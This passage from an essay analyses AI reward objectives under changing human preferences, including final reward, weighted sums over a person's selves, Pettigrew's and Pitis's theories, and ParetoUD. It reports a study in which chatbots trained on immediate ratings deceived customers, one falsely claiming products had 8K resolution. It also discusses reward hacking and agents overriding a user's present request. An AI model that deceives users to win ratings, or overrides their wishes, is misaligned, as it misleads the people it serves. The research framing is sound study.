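Ask the woman after the last step what the agent should have grown, and she will answer flowers, from the beginning. Final reward makes that answer the standard for the whole episode:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_H}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_H}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

The final reward is the initial reward with $\theta_H$ in place of $\theta_0$. The last step is step $H-1$, so $\theta_H$ is the wish the person holds just afterwards, and she may never have held it while the agent was working. If the gardener decides the morning after step 5 that she wants a lawn, an agent that foresaw this would have kept a lawn for the whole episode, even though she didn't want one at any of the six steps.

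In the original garden, the woman still wants flowers after step 5, so the agent plants flowers at step 0 and keeps them. The plan scores (0, 10). She wants vegetables at steps 0, 1 and 2 and gets none. There is no limit to how much her earlier self can lose, as with her later self under the initial reward.

An agent that optimizes the initial reward does what its employer asks at first and disappoints her later, whereas one that optimizes the final reward disappoints her from the start by planting flowers when she asks for vegetables. If she can dismiss that agent, she probably will, long before she comes to want the flowers.

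### The case for looking back

Carroll and colleagues give the usual argument for final reward, which is that people's wants and evaluations "are generally refined over time". They also report a similar idea from the ethics of nudging, the practice of steering people by changing how choices are presented. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have produced that judgement. For the same reason, Carroll and colleagues think final reward gives an agent "carte blanche" to influence people. This objection doesn't apply when the wish changes for outside reasons, because then nothing the agent does affects $\theta_H$. The remaining question is whether people's later judgement is better than their earlier judgement.

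Judging by what the person wants at the end clearly makes sense when she has learned something relevant. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated customers. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to rely on what it told her. She then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature she needed scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

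Some chatbots learned from ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero. One of these chatbots told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. Other chatbots learned from ratings that customers gave after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out, and both satisfaction and the true score rose.

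The customer's preferences stay fixed in this experiment. She needs 8K resolution before and after the purchase, and she would have given the later rating during the conversation if she had known the facts. So the result is good evidence for waiting until people know how things turned out, but not for favouring their later tastes. It also shows that the end of a conversation can be too early to ask for a rating.

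Unlike the customer's change of mind, the gardener's switch to flowers was not based on new information. The only reason to favor her final judgement is that it comes last.

### Later without being wiser

People often reason from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this works. It seems sound when Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film. It fails if she would be glad only because a drug had warped her judgement, or because misleading evidence on an expedition had convinced her that she had made an important discovery. An obvious repair is a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires, which says that a person should now prefer whatever she expects to prefer later, provided that the later preference will be reasonable and that she will then be at least as well placed to know the facts and judge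 what is valuable.

Harman rejects even the repaired principle. A fourteen-year-old who has decided to conceive can predict that she will love her child and be glad she had it. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't depend on a false belief, but she should still wait. Her love for the child will make the later preference reasonable, and she doesn't love the child yet.

In that example the choice causes the new preference, but Harman's point also applies when preferences change for outside reasons. Suppose the gardener starts to want flowers at step 3 because she has fallen in love with a man who breeds roses. She may then reasonably wish the bed had held roses all along. It doesn't follow that she had any reason to want them before she met him.

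*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) considers the same reasoning when one person decides for another. In its example, an old circus clown blesses his father for breaking his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. Howard thinks the father's mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one course of action, not the others. An agent cannot make this mistake under outside change, since the person ends up with the same wishes whatever the agent does.

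But Howard writes about parents partly to set aside the question of who has authority to decide. A parent may send a complaining child to exam classes because the child will be grateful once she gets into college. It is much less clear that a gardening agent may override a grown woman's request for vegetables for the same reason.

Final reward does better with temptation. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) argues that it can be rational to keep a resolution through a temporary change of preference, partly because one expects to regret giving in. Suppose Alice resolves on Monday to eat well, craves a burger on Wednesday, and is glad on Sunday that she held out. An assistant that scores the week by Sunday's wishes would refuse her the burger, even if she hadn't told it to. Final reward also handles the reverse case, where a ravenous Alice orders a week of fast food and changes her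 mind the next morning, as long as she is calm when the week ends.

In these arguments, though, later regret supports a plan the person has already made. Hinchman (2017), in *What On Earth Was I Thinking*, says that someone who forms an intention expects it to keep representing her "all the way out to plan's end". At the end, she is then judging something she set out to do. The gardener never set out to grow flowers, so there is no such plan for final reward to protect.

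A person's last wishes can also result from mental decline. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a man with dementia who wants care that would make him a serious burden to his family, and asks whether giving it to him is in his best interests overall. Dworkin defended letting people decide in advance how others should treat them if they develop dementia. *Advance decisions in dementia* disagrees and argues that patients keep some right to "contemporary autonomy" over what happens to them now.

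Even if that reply is right, it doesn't support final reward. It supports giving a patient a say over her present care, much as real-time reward would. Suppose an agent manages a woman's pension for thirty years and she develops dementia in the last year. Final reward would judge all thirty years by what she wants in the final week, and nobody in this debate seems to defend that.

A person can also learn and decline at the same time. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (2022) discusses the "response-shift problem", the question of whether a healthy person can foresee what living with dementia will be like. A patient may understand life with dementia better than her earlier self did but be a worse judge of almost everything else. Her final wishes would then deserve more weight on some matters than on others, but final reward gives them full authority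 on every matter.

### One step longer

Suppose the garden episode lasts seven steps, and just after the last step the woman goes back to wanting vegetables. Only $\theta_7$ counts, so the agent plants vegetables at step 0 and keeps them for six steps, which scores (6, 0). The extra step and her final change of mind reverse what the agent does on the first day. She wanted flowers at four of the seven steps, so by the wishes she held at each step, this plan earns only 2, while flowers throughout would have earned 8.

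Final reward depends on when the episode ends, and someone has to choose that point, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with the person's wishes. Suppose Alice's assistant is judged at the end of each week. If the week ends just before Sunday dinner, when she is hungry, burgers count as the right choice for the whole week, but if it ends an hour later, after she has eaten, vegetables do. Initial reward depends in the same way on when the episode starts, but the start often coincides with an instruction, while the end may only be the date a subscription runs out.

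An endless episode has no last step, so $\theta_H$ is undefined. The agent can instead use the wish the person eventually settles on, but if their wishes never settle, the formula can't be applied. Discounting doesn't help, because it reduces the weight of distant steps without determining which of the person's wishes to judge them by.

We could try to avoid this by judging longer and longer stretches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) does this for a fixed reward function, ranking one policy above another if its expected total stays higher from some step onwards. If we apply this rule to a garden where the woman wants vegetables at even-numbered steps and flowers at odd-numbered ones, we score the first $n$ steps by her wish at step $n$. When $n$ is even, the all-vegetables policy scores $n-1$ and the all-flowers policy scores 0. When $n$ is odd, the all-vegetables policy scores 0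 and the all-flowers policy scores $2(n-1)$. Neither policy is ever permanently ahead, because the lead changes at every step, and the margin keeps growing.

The answer can be more definite when wishes change at random. If a fair coin decides the wish at every step, each crop has an even chance of being the final wish, no matter how long the episode is. A step of vegetables is then worth 0.5 on average and a step of flowers is worth 1, so the agent grows flowers for every value of $H$. But if the episode never ended, there would be no final wish, and the agent would be following an average of the two wishes.

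### Planning for a wish that nobody holds yet

So far the agent has known what the woman will want at the end. Usually it has only a forecast, so it maximizes the expected final reward given what it has seen. Carroll and colleagues think final reward may be among the hardest of their objectives to optimize, though they expect that someone could find suitable Bellman updates. Under outside change this is easy to do. As before, $w$ is the part of the world state outside the agent's control, and the calculation starts from $V_H=0$:

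$$V_t(s,\theta)=\max_a\sum_{s',\theta'}T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)\left[\sum_{\hat\theta}P(\theta_H=\hat\theta\mid w',\theta')\,R_{\hat\theta}(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\theta')\right]$$

The inner sum scores each step by every wish the person might end up with, weighted by its probability. Present wishes matter only as evidence about the final one. The method works because the agent's later actions cannot change those probabilities. If they could, the score for step 0 would depend on how the agent chose to influence her at step 5.

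The resulting plan is consistent. If news changes the forecast, the agent may change course, but it will have planned for that possibility. The news also changes the scores of earlier steps, but the agent can no longer change those steps.

Suppose the woman will want flowers at the end with probability $p$ and vegetables otherwise, and the agent learns nothing more before then. Planting vegetables throughout has an expected final reward of $5(1-p)$, and planting flowers throughout has $10p$. Flowers are better once $p$ exceeds one third. The agent may therefore plant flowers for a woman who wants vegetables now and will probably still want them at the end.

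That threshold depends on the units. If a step of vegetables is worth $v$ to one possible final self and a step of flowers is worth $f$ to the other, the threshold is $v/(v+f)$. Dividing the flower self's marks by four raises the threshold from one third to two thirds. An agent that knows $\theta_H$ uses only one self's marks, but an uncertain agent needs a common scale to compare how much each possible final self would lose.

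The agent can often do better by responding to news. Suppose it learns at step 3 which wish will last:

| First crop | If she ends up wanting vegetables | If she ends up wanting flowers | Expected final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables, never replanted | 5 | 0 | $5-5p$ |
| Flowers, never replanted | 0 | 10 | $10p$ |
| Vegetables, replanted if wrong | 5 | 4 | $5-p$ |
| Flowers, replanted if wrong | 2 | 10 | $2+8p$ |

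The threshold for starting with flowers is still $p = 1/3$, but at that probability the chance to replant raises the expected reward from 3.33 to 4.67. At the same probability, each step of delay in learning the final wish lowers the expected reward by two thirds of a unit, until step 5, when it is too late to replant.

An irreversible crop removes this benefit. The vegetable self values Jerusalem artichokes at 1.1 per step, so an agent that optimizes the initial reward plants them whatever the forecast. Under final reward they are worth $5.5(1-p)$, because the agent cannot dig them up if she turns to flowers. Ordinary vegetables, which it can replace, are worth $5-p$. The artichokes are better only if $p$ is below one ninth, so even a modest chance that she will change her mind makes the agent choose the ordinary vegetables. If it will learn of her change only after step 5, when it is too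 late to replant, it has no reason to prefer a crop it can replace.

### Ratings of whole conversations

Developers can approximate final reward by asking people to rate a whole conversation after its last turn. Carroll and colleagues describe a chatbot whose users do this with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If every conversation has $H$ turns, a reward model trained on these ratings learns something like $R_{\theta_H}$, and a chatbot trained to maximize the total optimizes something like final reward. The approximation is close only if the user rates her own conversation, she judges the early turns by her wishes at the end, and the conversation contains enough evidence of those wishes.

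For example, a user asks a chatbot for blunt criticism of her short story. Halfway through the conversation, a friend phones with bad news, and by the end she wants kindness. She gives the whole conversation a thumbs-down, including the blunt replies she had asked for and liked. After enough ratings like this, the chatbot would be gentle from the first turn with anyone it predicted would want kindness by the end.

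Developers have a good reason to look beyond single replies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that models trained on next-turn rewards tend to favour that turn at the expense of the whole conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), models trained on judgements of whole teaching dialogues clearly beat models trained one turn at a time. But another language model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the judgements, so the experiment had no person whose wishes could change.

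A reward that arrives at the end is not necessarily final reward, because its timing doesn't determine whose wishes set the amount. As the reduction to an ordinary MDP showed, a developer can use any scoring rule and give the total reward after the last step. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trains a model to maximize its "expected final reward", where this means whether the model's last answer is correct. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model on conversations with itself and bases the reward on the outcome of each conversation.

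*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a case closer to final reward. An agent talks to a customer and gets a reward only when an outcome such as a purchase occurs. Whether she buys depends on what she wants by then, and training credits the earlier turns with the result. A purchase is evidence that she wants the product, but only weak evidence of what she now thinks of the conversation.

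Other recent methods are closer to real-time reward. In the multi-turn experiment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a reward model scores each reply given the conversation so far, and the total reward is the mean of these scores. *UserRL* (2025) also starts with a reward for each turn, then tries several ways of assigning credit across turns. One of them credits each turn with the discounted rewards that come after it, so a useful early question benefits from later success. Every reward still comes from a judgement made at its own turn, so early turns are not judged again by the person's later wishes.

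*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when people compare full trajectories, it can be hard to tell which steps deserve credit, and that shorter segments avoid this problem. If the rater's wishes are changing, shorter segments also change the objective. Someone who rates a whole episode judges all of it by what she wants at the end, but if she rates one step at a time, she judges each step by what she wants when she rates it. Developers who shorten the segments to make learning easier therefore move from final reward towards real-time reward, even if they don't intend to.

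## A weighted sum over all selves

The initial, final and real-time rewards all let a single self judge each step. In the garden, though, all six selves have an opinion about every step. We can write their marks in a grid, with a row for each self and a column for each step. The initial reward adds up the top row, and real-time reward adds up the diagonal, where each self judges its own step. A weighted sum uses the whole grid:

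$$U_{\text{W}}(\xi)=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}w_i\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_i}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of the self at step $i$. The inner sum is that self's score for the whole episode, including steps when the person wants something else.

Suppose every weight is 1, so that each step counts equally. In the original garden, three selves want vegetables and three want flowers. Growing flowers throughout earns $3\times10=30$, growing vegetables throughout earns $3\times5=15$, and changing crops at step 3 earns $3\times2+3\times4=18$. The agent therefore plants flowers at step 0 and keeps them, although the woman wants vegetables for the first half of the episode.

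No other choice of weights would make the agent change crops halfway. Each self cares about its crop equally at every step, so a step of growing either crop adds the same amount to the total at step 1 as at step 5. The agent therefore grows whichever crop adds more throughout, because replanting would waste a step. The timing of her wishes matters only because it determines how many selves favor each crop. But if each self cared only about its own step, every mark off the diagonal would be 0, and the equally weighted sum would be the same as real-time reward.

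When the agent knows how the wishes will change, $\sum_i w_iR_{\theta_i}$ is one fixed reward function, so Bellman's method gives a consistent plan. When the changes are uncertain, the agent also has to remember which wishes the person has already held, because the sum still gives weight to her past selves' rewards.

### Unanimity and Harsanyi's theorem

The publicity agent that maximizes real-time reward attacks both of the politician's parties, although both of his selves would rather it attacked neither. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum cannot make this mistake if all the weights are positive. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the score that self $i$ expects policy π to get over the whole episode. If every self prefers π′ to π, then $J_i(\pi')>J_i(\pi)$ for every $i$, and multiplying by positive weights and adding gives

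$$\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi')>\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)$$

So π does not have the highest total, and the agent won't choose it. The same holds if only one self prefers π′ and the others are indifferent, provided that self has positive weight. If its weight is zero, the agent could make that self worse off for no benefit to anyone.

Many rules besides adding respect unanimity when outcomes are certain. The case for adding depends on choices that involve chance and rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about groups of people. Carroll and colleagues note that combining one person's wishes across time resembles combining the wishes of different people, so we can apply the theorem to selves.

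Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for agents that choose between policies. Suppose that each self ranks gambles according to the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the combined ranking does too. One of these axioms, independence, says that if you prefer $p$ to $q$, you also prefer a gamble that gives $p$ or $r$ to one that gives $q$ or $r$ with the same chances. Suppose also that the combined ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every self is. Then the combined value must be a weighted sum of the selves' values, plus a constant:

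$$V_\Sigma=c+\sum_i w_iV_i$$

These assumptions allow negative weights. Pitis accepts this because a group might include a sociopath whose preferences ought to count against an option. Every weight is strictly positive if the combined ranking must also follow any preference that no self opposes.

We can see why other rules fail by multiplying the two totals in the garden instead of adding them. The plan that changes crops at step 3 scores $2\times4=8$, and each single-crop plan scores 0. If the agent instead tossed a coin at step 0 to choose one crop for the whole episode, the vegetable self would expect 2.5 and the flower self 5, so both would prefer the toss to the crop-changing plan. The multiplying rule scores the toss 0 however the coin lands, so it ranks the toss below that plan and violates unanimity. If we multiply the expected totals, the toss scores 12.5 and ranks first, but it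 also ranks above both of its possible results, which violates independence. Some people would accept that violation because a toss gives each self a fair chance, and so they have a reason to reject Harsanyi's conclusion.

The theorem also assumes that all the selves agree about probabilities. Suppose a seed packet has an even chance of containing beans or marigolds. One self likes beans and is nearly sure the packet contains them, while the other likes marigolds and is nearly sure it contains those. Both want the agent to plant the seeds, but at least one of them is badly mistaken. An agent that uses the true odds may reasonably choose something else. Positive weights therefore guarantee that the agent will follow a unanimous preference only if the selves would still share it when using the agent's probabilities.

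### Pettigrew's theory

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the most developed defence of a weighted sum for one person in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self has local utilities, which measure how strongly it wants each possible outcome. The person should make decisions using her global utilities, which are weighted averages of the local ones. She should also use her current probabilities, since they should already reflect whatever she has learned.

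One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. In his version, police work would make her value conformity more. To make the change come from outside, suppose that she will become more conformist with age whichever job she takes, and will then value the police job at 10 and the conservation job at 1. If her present self has weight α and her later self $1-\alpha$, the two jobs are worth

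$$3\alpha+10(1-\alpha)\quad\text{and}\quad5\alpha+1(1-\alpha)$$

She should join the police if α is below $9/11$. In the original version, she keeps her present values if she becomes a conservation officer, so the job is worth 5 whatever the weights, and the threshold is $5/7$. The thresholds differ because in the original her choice determines which later self is included in the sum. When the change comes from outside, the same selves, or the same range of possible selves with the same probabilities, judge every plan.

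Pettigrew's argument for averaging relies on a "principle of minimal mutilation" rather than Harsanyi's theorem. The principle requires the combined utilities to be no further from the selves' own utilities than necessary. For example, the vegetable self assigns the two single-crop plans utilities of 5 and 0, and the flower self assigns them 0 and 10. Taking the higher utility for each plan gives 5 and 10. If we plot each pair of utilities as a point, this combination is 10 away from the vegetable self and 5 away from the flower self. The weighted average with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 1 and 8, which is closer to both, at distances of about 8.9 and 2.2. Pettigrew shows that for any combination that isn't a weighted average, some other combination is closer to every self, and that this is never true of a weighted average.

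This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we add up the differences instead, which is called the city-block measure, nothing is closer to both selves than 5 and 10. Pettigrew rules out this measure with a condition about two people who rank a pair of options the same way until one of them swaps their marks for the pair. If both people's marks for one pair are as far apart as their marks for another pair, swapping either pair must increase the distance between the two people by the same amount. This condition is much less obvious than the conclusion it supports, so someone who doubts averaging could reasonably doubt the condition too. Harsanyi's theorem seems to give better support.

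Averaging also avoids Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of attractive conditions. Pettigrew points out that weighted averages of numerical utilities can meet the corresponding conditions. They respect unanimity, no self is a dictator if more than one has weight, and the comparison of two options doesn't depend on a third if the weights are set without looking at the selves' utilities.

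### Forecasting the votes of later selves

A weighted sum over all selves includes the wishes of future selves, so someone has to predict what those wishes will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people can't do this for some of the most important changes in their lives. For example, someone who has never been a parent can't imagine being one well enough to know what she would value as a parent.

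Pettigrew answers that she can treat her later utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. She can list the possibilities and use evidence about other people to estimate how likely each one is. Paul objects that this would make her defer to other people's values instead of making an authentic choice. Pettigrew replies that the evidence often justifies a range of probabilities, and the theory says she may choose by any of them.

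Pettigrew's reply works best when there is little evidence. Suppose an agent has good records of many similar gardeners and estimates from them a probability $p$ that the woman will come to want flowers at step 3. Otherwise she will want vegetables throughout. With one vote per step and a chance to replant once her wish is clear, starting with vegetables is worth $30-12p$ and starting with flowers is worth $12+18p$. If 70 per cent of similar gardeners turned to flowers, the agent would plant flowers on the first day for a woman who asked for vegetables, mainly because of what other people went on to want. The reply does little to help her because the range of justified probabilities is narrow here.

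But the objection also applies beyond weighted sums. Optimizing real-time or final reward requires the same forecasts, and Paul's worry applies to any agent that acts on a wish the person doesn't yet have.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Flowers win by 30 to 15 partly because the flower self's scores are larger. The flower self gives 2 for a step of its crop and the vegetable self gives 1, but that difference may only reflect how each self uses the scale. A simple remedy is to rescale each self's scores so that its worst available plan gets 0 and its best gets 1. Both single-crop plans then get 1 from three selves and 0 from the other three, so they tie at 3.

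Pettigrew rejects this "zero-one rule" because it lets imagined outcomes change how much a person values real ones. He describes Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrifying things that could happen. Each new horror replaces the last as the outcome scored 0, which raises the value of everything else, including a lemon ice cream. A similar problem can arise in the garden if the agent could also grow weeds, which nobody wants. Suppose weeds give the flower self $-10$ per step and the vegetable self 0. The flower self's scores now range from $-50$ to 10, so its normalized score for growing vegetables throughout rises from 0 to $50/60$.

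| Plan | One vote per step | Rescaled | Rescaled, with weeds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables throughout | 15 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Flowers throughout | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Vegetables, then flowers from step 3 | 18 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The possibility of weeds breaks the tie in favour of vegetables, although no self would ever choose weeds. The flower self loses influence because it dreads weeds.

Pettigrew looks instead for something that matters to the person as much as it did before. Aneri's preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, might not change as she becomes more conformist. The difference in value between two lives that are identical except for the flavour could then be the same for both selves, and this difference supplies a common unit. A whole life with chocolate ice cream may still not be worth the same to both selves, because its value also depends on her job.

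A common unit doesn't fix the zero point. As with real-time reward, the zero point matters only if the person's choices can affect what her later selves want. If they can't, a common unit is enough. Pettigrew's theory covers choices that affect later wants, so he asks people to make a harder comparison, between how much their valuation of one outcome has changed and how much they value one outcome over another.

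In the garden example, the woman might say that an hour on her sunny bench matters as much to her as it always has. If the vegetable self would give up one such hour for a step of vegetables, and the flower self would give up two for a step of flowers, then the marks of 1 and 2 are on the same scale. This method relies on her being right about the bench. If she now enjoys it more because she likes looking at the garden, an hour there is worth more to the flower self than to the vegetable self, and two hours understate how much she wants flowers. Someone who distrusts all such comparisons could refuse to compare selves, but could not then rank many plans.

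Even with a perfect scale, we would still have to decide how many votes each self should get. Doubling a self's weight has the same effect on the plan as doubling its marks, so a mistake about either one can change the result. Giving each step one vote assumes that a wish should count for more the longer the person holds it, and that wishes she holds before or after the episode shouldn't count. If she wanted flowers only at step 5, vegetables would win by 25 to 10. If she kept wanting flowers for twenty years afterward and those selves had votes too, flowers would win easily.

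Pettigrew thinks reason places few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, for instance because they share its memories or values or made sacrifices that benefit it. He doesn't require equal weights, since a person might then feel alienated from her own decisions. A thirty-year-old, for example, would have to give her eighty-year-old self as much weight as her present self, even if the two had little in common.

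When people can influence their own values, equal weights can also favour whichever choice would make a person like what she is going to get anyway. This problem disappears when the change in values comes from outside, but the worry about alienation remains. In the garden example, the woman asks for vegetables and the agent tells her that her later selves' wishes outweigh her present one.

### Whether past wishes count

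A weighted sum also gives votes to past selves. If Parfit, who wanted to be a poet until he was 24, had one vote for each year from 7 to 75, 17 of the 68 votes would be for poetry. Those votes would still count when he was 70, even if he hadn't wanted to write a poem for decades.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew calls this view the irrelevance of past values and argues against it, but not with the critics' usual example. In that example, Bill, a lifelong atheist, has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only present and future wishes count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept.

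Brandt replied that we can ignore Bill's new wish because it isn't "ideal". But Pettigrew points out that Brandt has already ruled out Bill's past wishes, which leaves no wishes to act on. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them because he is afraid. He compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day. She has an accident on the way home and calls for a priest as she is dying. Few people would say her years of atheism count against her wish for a priest, because her values really have changed.

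Pettigrew uses two examples to argue for giving weight to past wishes. The first is Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school and later put her own interests on hold to give Roshni a good education. The grandmother hoped that Roshni would go to university, and after her death it seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight. The second is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She stayed at home to study while her friends went out, so that she could support herself later. Now she has lost interest in music and wants to study physics, which she can do only because of that earlier work. Pettigrew argues that she owes some weight to the wishes of the selves who made those sacrifices, and more weight if the sacrifices were larger.

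An obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, while Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's earlier selves kept its values as long as it existed. This treats her selves almost as separate people, which is the assumption Beck questioned in the case of the Russian nobleman. If Blandine is one person who changed her mind, it's less clear that she owes anything to anyone.

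Even if Pettigrew is right, his argument supports giving weight only to past selves who gave something up. If the woman spent a spring clearing stones from the bed to grow vegetables, that past self might have a claim on her later self, who wants flowers and benefits from the cleared soil, but she would have no such claim if she had merely wanted vegetables. A DR-MDP records what each self wants but not what it gave up for the others, so whoever sets the weights would have to account for those sacrifices.

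### When past selves lose their votes

An agent that follows Brandt's view can abandon its own plans. Suppose the woman wants vegetables at steps 0 to 3 and flowers at steps 4 and 5, and a step of flowers is worth 1.5 to the flower self. At each step, the agent gives one vote each to the present self and every future self.

| Step | Vegetable selves counted | Flower selves counted | Vegetables to the end | Plant flowers now |
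|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

At step 0 the agent plants vegetables and intends to keep them. At step 2 it digs them up, even though the woman still wants vegetables then, will still want them at step 3, and the agent has learned nothing new. It changes its plan only because two of the selves that want vegetables are now in the past and it no longer counts them. If the agent had kept counting all six selves, vegetables would still have been ahead at step 2, by 16 to 9.

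The result is one step of vegetables and three of flowers, which scores $(1, 4.5)$. Under the weights the agent used at step 0, this is worth 13, less than either single-crop plan. If the agent had instead chosen one crop at random for the whole episode, with a 30 per cent chance of vegetables, the expected score would have been 1.5 for the vegetable self and 5.25 for the flower self, so all six selves would have preferred that. The agent gave positive weight to every self it counted at each step, but it changed the weights along the way, so its actions as a whole violate unanimity.

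The same thing can happen when the agent keeps some weight on the past but gives more to the selves closest to the present. The philosopher Arif Ahmed raised this problem for Parfit's view that we may care less about distant future selves because we have less in common with them. We lose many memories within an hour and the rest slowly. Two selves an hour apart can therefore deserve very different weights if they are close to the present, but nearly equal weights if they are a year away. As the year passes, the ratio between their weights changes, and the preferred plan may change too.

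Pettigrew accepts that his theory permits such reversals and that they make people exploitable. Someone whose preference switches from one musical to another between morning and afternoon may pay for a ticket to the first and then pay again to swap it for the second. He denies that this makes her irrational, because she may never meet anyone who offers her both trades, and no other set of preferences would do better in every situation. There is also no fixed point of view from which to judge the result, since her morning and afternoon selves disagree about which musical is better.

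This defence is much weaker for the garden agent. The agent will certainly reach step 2, whether or not it meets anyone who wants to exploit it. Every self also prefers the random choice at step 0, which provides a point of view from which to judge the result. A person may be unable to stop her concern for her past selves from fading, but designers can tell an agent to keep its initial weights.

### Objectives with different time preferences

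Keeping the starting weights is harder than it sounds when the things being added discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with someone who can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, but she discounts play by half for each day she has to wait. A day of work is worth 0.3, and she discounts it by only a tenth per day. She values a plan by adding the two totals:

| Plan | Value today |
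|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day she faces the same table, so she plays again, and she ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Her liking for work and her liking for play never changed, and either one alone would give her a consistent plan.

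Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights avoids this problem in general. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of tomorrow's situation by the two objectives, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ their discount factors, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights. Seen from today, tomorrow is worth $w_1\gamma_1V_1+w_2\gamma_2V_2$. If the agent uses the same weights tomorrow and discounts the combined total by $\gamma_\Sigma$, tomorrow is worth $\gamma_\Sigma(w_1V_1+w_2V_2)$. The agent will keep to its plan in every situation only if these agree whatever $V_1$ and $V_2$ are, which requires

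$$w_1\gamma_1=w_1\gamma_\Sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2=w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

If both weights are nonzero, then $\gamma_1=\gamma_2$. So a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't consistently combine objectives with different discount factors.

The solution is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. The woman who played on the first day then starts the second with a weight of 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Playing once more and then working is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times2.7=2.68$, and working from now on is worth $0.9\times3=2.70$, so she works. The weight on play falls further each day relative to the weight on work, so she keeps to her plan.

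This makes the reward non-Markovian, because the value of a day of play depends on what happened before. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. If the discount factors never vary, the agent can compute these numbers from the step number, which the garden's state already includes. The extra numbers are necessary when the discount depends on what the agent does or where it is. Pitis leaves open how to set $\gamma_\Sigma$, which he regards as a question about values that mathematics can't settle.

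The drawback of consistency is that the starting weights determine all the later ones, so the first self's view of the future governs everything that follows. Pitis considers giving every later self a positive weight from the start, as $U_{\text{W}}$ does. That works for six steps, but in an endless task with bounded utilities, the weights must shrink for the sum to stay finite. Some finite group of early selves then has nearly all the influence. He concludes that people "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors", and proposes giving up a little consistency.

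His method, historical discounting, mixes the weights carried over from the past with fresh weights that reflect what the person wants now. The carried-over weights count for a fraction η and the fresh ones for $1-\eta$. He tested it on a version of the work and play example in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play over the first ten steps:

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
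|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first self gets almost everything it wanted, because it cares little about what happens after fifty steps. The later selves eventually get their occasional play, but only after a long wait. A lower η would shorten that wait but give the first self less of what it wanted.

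Historical discounting also falls between Brandt's view, which gives past wishes no weight, and a fixed sum, which never reduces their weight. Suppose η is 0.9 per year and all of Parfit's wishes have the same discount factor. Just after he stopped wanting to be a poet at 24, poetry would have kept nearly all its weight. It would have dropped to about 35 per cent by age 34 and about 12 per cent by age 44.

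## Requiring that no self be made worse off

A weighted sum needs a common scale for the selves' marks and a weight for each self, and both are hard to justify. An agent can do without either if it gives every self a veto. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, called ParetoUD. With $J_\theta(\pi)$ again for the expected return by $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for inaction, a policy is "unambiguously desirable", the UD in the name, if

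$$J_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

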